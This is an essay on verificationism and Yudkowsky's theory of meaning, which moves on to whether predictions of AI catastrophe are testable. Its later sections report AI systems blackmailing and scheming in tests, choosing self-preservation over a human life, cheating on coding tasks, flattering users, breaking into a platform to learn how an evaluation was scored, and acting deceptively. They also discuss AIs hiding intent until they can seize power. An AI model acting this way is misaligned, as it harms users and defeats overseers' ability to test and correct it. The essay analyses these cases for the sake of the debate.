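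Each extra law makes a theory less probable at the start. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs that are 100 bits long, so a theory of that length starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It needs roughly 100 bits of evidence to overcome this, where one bit doubles the odds. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to add a law that photons vanish when they are out of reach. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the theory with this law starts out about a million times less probable than the theory without it. Both predict the same observations on Earth, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. A Bayesian can thus have good grounds for choosing between two theories even if nobody will ever make an observation that favours either.

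Yudkowsky decided that simplicity was only part of the explanation. People do not need a separate belief about the photon, because they already believe the laws of physics on the basis of a great many experiments, and those laws imply that the photon continues to exist. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out would be belief in the "additional invisible", because no known law implies the speck and no evidence of it will ever turn up. He advises against giving such beliefs more probability than they had to start with.

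Schlick had called it meaningless to say that every electron contains an undetectable nucleus. For Yudkowsky the nucleus would be an additional invisible, and the claim that it exists would be meaningful, though nobody would have any reason to believe it.

The difference could matter in practice. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that sets off to found a colony so far away that its passengers can never send a message home. Anyone who pays for the ship purely for the colonists' sake has to believe that the colonists will go on existing once they are out of reach.

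### The cake in the Sun

Yudkowsky denied being a positivist in his 2008 post "No Logical Positivist I". He argued that if the verification principle were true, it would be meaningless to say that the ship still exists, because its existence would not change the result of any experiment. He held a correspondence theory of truth, under which a belief is true if it matches reality and the ship either exists or does not.

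His other example was the claim that a chocolate cake suddenly formed in the centre of the Sun and then dissolved. Nobody could ever check this, but Yudkowsky counted it as meaningful because everyone knows what cakes and suns are and what it is for one thing to be inside another. He also thought it almost certainly false. The claim that there was hydrogen and helium there instead is just as hard to check against the cake claim, but it follows from well-tested beliefs about the Sun and is probably true.

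Several readers replied that the positivists would have agreed with him. The positivists had allowed logic to build meaningful statements out of verifiable parts. If "*A* happened" and "*B* happened" are both verifiable, then "*A* and *B* happened" is meaningful even if the events are too far apart for anyone to check both. Another reader pointed out that "Chocolate cakes rarely materialize spontaneously" is testable and implies that a chocolate cake in the Sun is unlikely. In 2009 Yudkowsky asked someone to look up what the positivists had actually believed, and a reader cited a 1931 paper in which Blumberg and Feigl held that a statement can conflict with the laws of nature and still be meaningful.

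The readers were right about Schlick's version of the principle, since we can conceive of someone looking into the Sun and seeing a cake. The example is a stronger objection to Ayer's early view that statements about the past are predictions. The cake left no trace, so the statement that it existed seems to predict nothing.

### A rule about causes

By 2012 Yudkowsky wanted a rule about meaning as well as one about belief. *The Useful Idea of Truth* opened a series of posts on the subject, which he wrote as groundwork for another series on "Friendly AI". In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he looked for a rule that would admit only meaningful statements without excluding in advance anything that could be true. The rule could not require a statement's truth to make a difference to the senses, because that would exclude the cake claim. It also could not require that some arrangement of atoms make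 the statement true, because no arrangement of atoms makes quantum mechanics true.

Yudkowsky proposed that a universe is a connected network of causes and effects, and that a meaningful statement must be about "stuff you can find in relation to yourself by tracing out causal links". One can trace the links in either direction. People can therefore talk meaningfully about a spaceship that has left and can no longer affect them, because they saw the shipyard that built it. "Post-utopian" and "colonial alienation" fail the test because they lead only to each other. The discussion of a follow-up post, *Causal Reference*, adds that people must have been able to learn about that kind of link from cases they could observe. This would exclude a type of experience that the brain produces but that never affects anything, since nobody could have discovered the link between the two.

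Critics objected that causation may belong to people's models and not to the world. Yudkowsky had explained causes in terms of probabilities, which he regarded as degrees of belief. One commenter noted that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal diagrams Yudkowsky was using, had remarked that causality disappears when one studies the whole universe. Someone who knew every fact about the past and future would have no use for the idea. Another commenter replied that physics does contain something like causal structure, because what happens at a point in the next instant depends only on conditions nearby. But this commenter admitted that the basic equations work almost equally well in both directions of time. They therefore do not explain why causes come before effects. If the critics are right, the rule only limits people to talking about what their own models connect to them, which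 would bring it close to Hempel's proposal of an approved "empiricist language".

*Mixed Reference* completes the scheme by adding logic. Its example is the statement that, with two apples in one pile on a table and three in another, the product of the two numbers is six. There is no six on the table, but the statement is not pure mathematics either, because eating an apple would make it false. Yudkowsky's "Great Reductionist Thesis" holds that people will eventually be able to express everything meaningful as a combination of physical and logical reference.

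This sounds like Hume's two classes, but the word "eventually" allows time for a claim to be analysed. For a long time nobody could explain in these terms what it means to say that Kennedy would have lived if Oswald had not shot him, until researchers developed a formal theory of causal models. Yudkowsky concluded that if philosophers have not yet managed to analyse a claim, they should keep trying and not dismiss it at once, as Ayer had used his principle to do.

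### A softer positivism and a stricter one

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Yudkowsky was too quick to disown the positivists. In 2009 he proposed a "soft positivism", in which a statement is meaningful if it describes a state of the material universe that someone could look up in the logs of an imagined machine running the universe. By this rule, the cake claim is meaningful and "Rights are inalienable" is not. One commenter objected that the rule no longer involves verification. It requires meaningful statements to reduce to some set of basic facts, but doesn't specify what those facts are. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is not physical can suppose that the logs record conscious experiences too.

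Alexander was more convincing on how to use the idea in an argument. He and his uncle had been arguing about whether Democratic presidents are bad for the American economy, and they got nowhere until they agreed that they were really asking about GDP, which they could look up. He thought people should be suspicious of claims they refuse to connect with any evidence, though he did not insist on giving up every such claim.

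He took the same position in *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* (2013), where he grouped Hume, the positivists and Yudkowsky's 2012 posts as versions of one good idea. He wrote that the ancient philosophers who thought everything was made of atoms were wrong about light but still partly right. When a reader suggested justifying positivism by its results, such as moving money from theology to clinical trials, Alexander replied that this might be circular, because positivists think theology is worthless on the grounds that it fails their own test. Other readers said that judging an idea by whether it works is pragmatism anyway.

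*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) argues that Yudkowsky should have been stricter. It says that claiming something "really exists" is meaningless if the claim doesn't change what people expect to experience, and it applies this even to the claim that our own world exists. On this view, the photon remains part of a model that makes good predictions after it goes out of reach, and there is no further question of whether it is real. The post also uses Yudkowsky's argument from simplicity against him, arguing that "these equations describe my expectations" is a more modest claim than "these equations describe the universe" and leads to the same predictions.

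The spaceship is a difficulty for this view, because if it means nothing to say that the colonists exist, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to help them. The post concedes that this is a tough question and that it arises just as much for people nearby, since claims about their inner experiences would be meaningless too. It expresses the hope that everything "adds up to normality". Ayer had tried to avoid making such claims meaningless by giving a behavioural account of other minds.

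### What the rule keeps of Ayer, Popper and Quine

Yudkowsky kept Ayer's link between factual belief and the anticipation of experience, but dropped Ayer's verdict that untestable claims are nonsense. He also did not try to translate claims about unseen things into claims about experience. His rule avoids Church's proof because it concerns what a person expects, not what a sentence entails. Whatever Church could derive about a wet table, believing in the Absolute does not make anyone more likely to expect the table to be wet. But someone can always insist that a belief affects what he expects, and the rule cannot be used to prove him wrong until he makes a definite prediction.

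The question of what a belief forbids comes from Popper. But Popper denied that evidence ever makes a theory more probable, while Yudkowsky's method depends on the idea that it can. Letting evidence change a claim's probability helps with claims that no observation could contradict outright. For example, "There is at least one unicorn" is not falsifiable, but every thorough search that fails to find one makes it less probable.

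The philosopher Stefan Schubert agreed with an earlier writer on LessWrong that Yudkowsky's philosophy belongs broadly to the naturalistic tradition associated with Quine. Like Quine, Yudkowsky pictures beliefs as a network in which only some beliefs connect directly to experience. He departed from Quine in 2012 by treating logic as a separate source of meaning, since Quine had denied that there was a sharp boundary between logical and empirical truths. Yudkowsky is also stricter about what people may do when a prediction fails. A Bayesian can save a belief by revising others, as Quine allowed, but only to the extent that those revisions are probable. The researcher who sees no rods in the sputum may blame her microscope, but only in proportion to how often microscopes go wrong.

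## Can claims about AI catastrophe be tested? The dispute from 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky is now better known for his prediction about AI than for his advice on beliefs. He thinks that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. The cause would be misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics have applied his own test to this belief, asking what it leads anyone to expect before the catastrophe. They often call the belief "unfalsifiable", a word they use for several different complaints.

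### Four complaints

| Complaint about the prediction | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| It is meaningless | A conceivable observation that would bear on it |
| It is unscientific | A possible observation that would contradict it |
| It has predicted nothing so far that its rivals do not | An observation that was more probable on this theory than on theirs |
| Nobody can check it before the event | A warning sign that would come in time |

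The claim that AI could cause human extinction is meaningful by the Vienna Circle's standard, which required only that a statement be verifiable in principle. It is easy to describe what human extinction would look like. Nobody would be left to confirm it, but Schlick argued that a statement about a mountain on the far side of the moon was meaningful even if nobody could ever get there.

Whether the prediction is unscientific in Popper's sense depends on its wording. "AI will one day kill everyone" has no deadline, so it can't be refuted however long people survive. "Any superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone within a year" is falsifiable, because it would be false if anyone were still alive a year after one was built. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is closer to the second, so most of the argument has been about the other two complaints.

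### The Mechanize essay

Both complaints appear in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They ask for a theory supported by evidence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as that evidence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems".

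This is a fair demand by Yudkowsky's own standards. He believes the photon still exists when it is out of reach, because well-tested laws imply that it does. A prediction of a catastrophe that nobody has seen could have the same support, but only if it follows from a theory that has passed tests of its own.

The theory concerns gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in its network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced a species that likes ice cream. They conclude that developers cannot predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can only act on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think training is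 more like bringing up a child, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that developers can adjust all those numbers only through a simple scoring rule and a standard updating method, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Nobody has tested either analogy on an AI that could defeat its developers, and neither supports a forecast about such an AI the way the conservation of energy supports belief in the photon.

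### Six incidents

Yudkowsky and Soares did offer evidence from existing systems, in an online supplement to the book:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
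- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They wrote that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues replied that every item on the list is human behaviour, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They added that such behaviour is rare.

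S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, offered a better candidate for an alien drive. One version of ChatGPT had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. S.K. also doubted that human drives would be very reassuring, since humans have committed genocide. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that even one superintelligent human would pose a high risk of disaster, but S.K. thought that one such person could not carry out a genocide and then rebuild civilisation.

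Much of this dispute resembles the argument about the tree in the forest. Both sides agree about what the systems did, and neither had specified which failures its theory ruled out. An AI that learned from human writing will probably misbehave in ways that have some human precedent, whatever its goals are, so the incidents' resemblance to human behavior is weak evidence of human motives. The incidents are evidence against the view that making AIs behave well would be easy.

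It is less clear whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for foreseeing such failures. Another reader on the forum pointed to a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start. So researchers knew before MIRI existed that a machine could earn its reward in a way nobody wanted.

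Barnett and colleagues also argue from the fact that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. S.K. replied that no existing model could survive without people, so none would gain anything from a plot. If that is right, the absence of plots is about as probable on either theory and should hardly change the odds. People can assume the cookies are harmless mainly because few colleagues turn out to be poisoners, and there is no comparable record for superintelligences.

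### Endpoints and paths

Matthew Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's communications strategy. He wrote that anyone whose model justifies great confidence in doom should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before it. He knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them, and called it a "cop-out".

Some outcomes can be predicted even when the steps leading to them cannot. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the probability that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Defenders of MIRI also often cite Stockfish, a chess program whose moves a human opponent cannot predict, though he can be sure of losing. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are predictable, such as the equilibrium of a chemical reaction, but in that case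 chemists have strong theoretical and experimental grounds for the prediction. He objected that the chess comparison assumes AI and humanity are playing a zero-sum game, with all the people on one side and all the machines on the other.

Another commenter proposed a more useful comparison, to an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer may have no idea what colour the asteroid is, but he can say where in the sky it should appear next week. A correct theory of the endpoint usually predicts something about the way there, even if it doesn't predict everything, and it is reasonable to ask Yudkowsky what his theory predicts.

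In its strategy, MIRI concedes much of the complaint that nobody can check the prediction in time. It says that demonstrations cannot really show the capabilities that worry it most, and that by the time they can, it will be too late. The book explains this with the idea of a single critical try. Developers can test their safety methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods still have to work once it is strong enough to succeed if it tries.

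Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp break. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend some time in a similar position. Developers could then see what goes wrong and correct it, as they have done from GPT-1 to GPT-5. One defender of the book replied that there will still be a first time that an AI has a real chance of seizing power, even if it reaches that point gradually. S.K. added that models often detect when someone is testing them, and that an AI may not rebel until it can win. In that case, a safe AI and one waiting to rebel would behave alike for years.

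A theory with this feature might be true, but the feature protects it from contrary evidence. That gives its supporters a reason to be less confident, unless their other arguments are very good. One commenter in a related discussion thought a claim was suspicious when someone made it with high confidence and it couldn't be checked in practice. This seems to describe the problem better than the word "unfalsifiable".

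Yudkowsky replied to the charge of unfalsifiability with a parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. The spokesman for a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated promises that investors will get all their money back in two years. A sceptic warns that the company is a fraud but cannot say whether it will collapse by then, so the spokesman calls the warning unfalsifiable. The spokesman's promise is easier to refute, but a sensible investor would still believe the sceptic, because the investor has heard how other Ponzi schemes ended. The parable shows that a vague warning can be justified, but not that the warning about AI catastrophe is justified.

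### Is the complaint symmetric?

A commenter on LessWrong compared the dispute to the cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People worried about AI had predicted that the fire would grow, while others expected it to go out. The commenter thought this testable prediction was coming true. But if someone agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will survive, neither that person nor the worriers have made a distinctive prediction against the other.

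After discussing the point with Barnett, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said more generally that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If both predict the same things up to a certain date, neither can be tested against the other until then, and it makes no sense to criticize only one of them for this.

Another commenter, Martin Randall, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes "Jesus will not come again", but if he doesn't, "Jesus will come again" could still be true. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return makes the second claim slightly less probable. Randall is right about falsifiability in Popper's sense, as the unicorn example showed, but Kokotajlo's point about likelihood ratios is also correct and matters more for deciding what to believe about AI.

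It applies to optimists as well. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and fix problems during the middle period, but nobody has yet seen whether that will work on an AI strong enough to resist. Optimists can point out that engineers made cars and planes safer by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is different because a fatal error would leave no one to learn from it. Kokotajlo thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual at making specific predictions, but that he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

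### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky did make a testable forecast. He was debating the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, and they looked for a question on which their numerical forecasts differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded their positions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

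The question was whether an AI built before the International Math Olympiad could win a gold medal, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's wording appears in the description of the Manifold betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem and an 8% chance of winning gold. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

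According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each solved five of the six problems and failed the hardest one. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's systems had reached silver level the year before, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that they had taken up to three days on some problems.

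Christiano had acknowledged, in a comment that Manifold preserves, that the two men had sometimes spoken of the end of 2025 instead of that summer's contest. The July results satisfied both versions. At the stated odds, the likelihood ratio is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

in Yudkowsky's favour, or somewhat more, since he had said "above" 16%. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 on this kind of question. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Both men thought that gold was unlikely, so Christiano could gain very little from being right.

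Even this may overstate what people learned that July. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* pointed out that earlier systems could already solve problems of nearly the same difficulty, which means much of the evidence predated the medals.

The bet was about how fast AI would improve. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But an optimist who expected rapid progress and a good outcome would have given the medal the same probability as a pessimist who expected rapid progress and extinction, so the medal was not evidence for either view over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1). MIRI's Rob Bensinger quoted a commenter who admired Christiano's readiness to bet but found the subject weak and unrelated to the real disagreement.

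A larger wager has the same limitation. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, pays the philosopher William MacAskill and two others if American output per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if the probability of such growth is above 20%, their share of the total stake. A boom of that size could precede either a disaster or a very prosperous century.

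### Betting on survival

People can bet on extinction itself, and *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes one such bet. A pessimist who wins cannot collect, so two people negotiating a similar bet under the essay by Barnett and colleagues considered having the optimist pay at once and the pessimist repay a larger sum years later.

The optimist calculated that if shares grew by 7.5% a year, his money would multiply by 1.075⁹ ≈ 1.92 in nine years. He saw only a 75% chance that the other person would repay him, so he wanted 1.92 / 0.75 ≈ 2.56 times his stake. He thought default far more likely than extinction. The price of such a bet depends heavily on how much the two people trust each other, and it may be a poor measure of what either thinks of AI.

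Estimates without a wager raise a different problem, because survival may be only weak evidence against them. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the risk of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Suppose the figure is exactly 10% and a rival puts the risk at practically zero. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. Someone who started at even odds between the two would lower the probability of the researcher's view from 50% to 47%. If the risk stayed the same each decade, between six and seven decades of survival would count against the estimate as much as the Olympiad counted against Christiano.

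This doesn't make the estimate empty. It could be a good reason to spend money on safety, and a person can have grounds for a probability without many trials. A commenter on a Cosmos Institute essay gave the example of a symmetrical die with 1,500 sides, whose odds we can work out without ever seeing it rolled. But everyone accepts the model that produces the number for the die. The commenters who praised the essay for preferring "falsifiable mechanisms" to grand numerical predictions had a point, because a claim about how an AI comes to deceive its developers can be tested much sooner than a claim about what will happen over the decade.

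The claim that doom is nearly certain once superintelligence exists is sharper. Suppose that a pessimist gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving the first ten years after someone builds one, and an optimist gives it 90%. If humanity survived those ten years, the evidence would favour the optimist by 90 to 1. The pessimist could still say that the machine had not been a superintelligence, which is the kind of rescue that Popper warned about. To prevent this, the two would have to agree on a definition of superintelligence before anyone built the machine.

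### Two events in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the newspaper reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

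The Mechanize essay came closest to predicting the break-in. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which an AI seeks a high score by means its developers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. They also expected AIs that could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. But Yudkowsky and Soares had included cheating on coding tasks in their list of six, and they too expected AIs to pursue goals that only partly match what developers want. An attack aimed at the scoring system fits both accounts, but it fits less well with the expectation that bad behaviour would remain rare and minor.

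OpenAI found a problem before release and shelved the model, much as Barnett and colleagues would have hoped. But they had also written that models became "dramatically more controllable" from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and a reader who extended that trend would not have expected a newer model to be more deceptive. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both the failure and the successful test, because the model came before the critical try they describe, when failure was still survivable.

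Barnett and colleagues gave no probabilities for events like these, and the passages they quote from the book contain none. Anyone who assigns them now already knows what happened. Each side accuses the other of scoring predictions this way, and both could avoid it by writing down their probabilities beforehand. They could forecast whether methods that stop deception in one model will still work in a much more capable one. Barnett's argument suggests that they mostly will, or that developers will soon find replacements. It is harder to say what Yudkowsky's suggests. S.K. quotes him as allowing a decent chance that companies would bring chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If successful and failed patches are equally probable on his theory, neither result can support it.

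*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes that OpenAI find a testable claim on which optimists and MIRI disagree, then stake its reputation on being able to control its AI in that respect. The claim would have to be definite enough that nobody could deny a failure.
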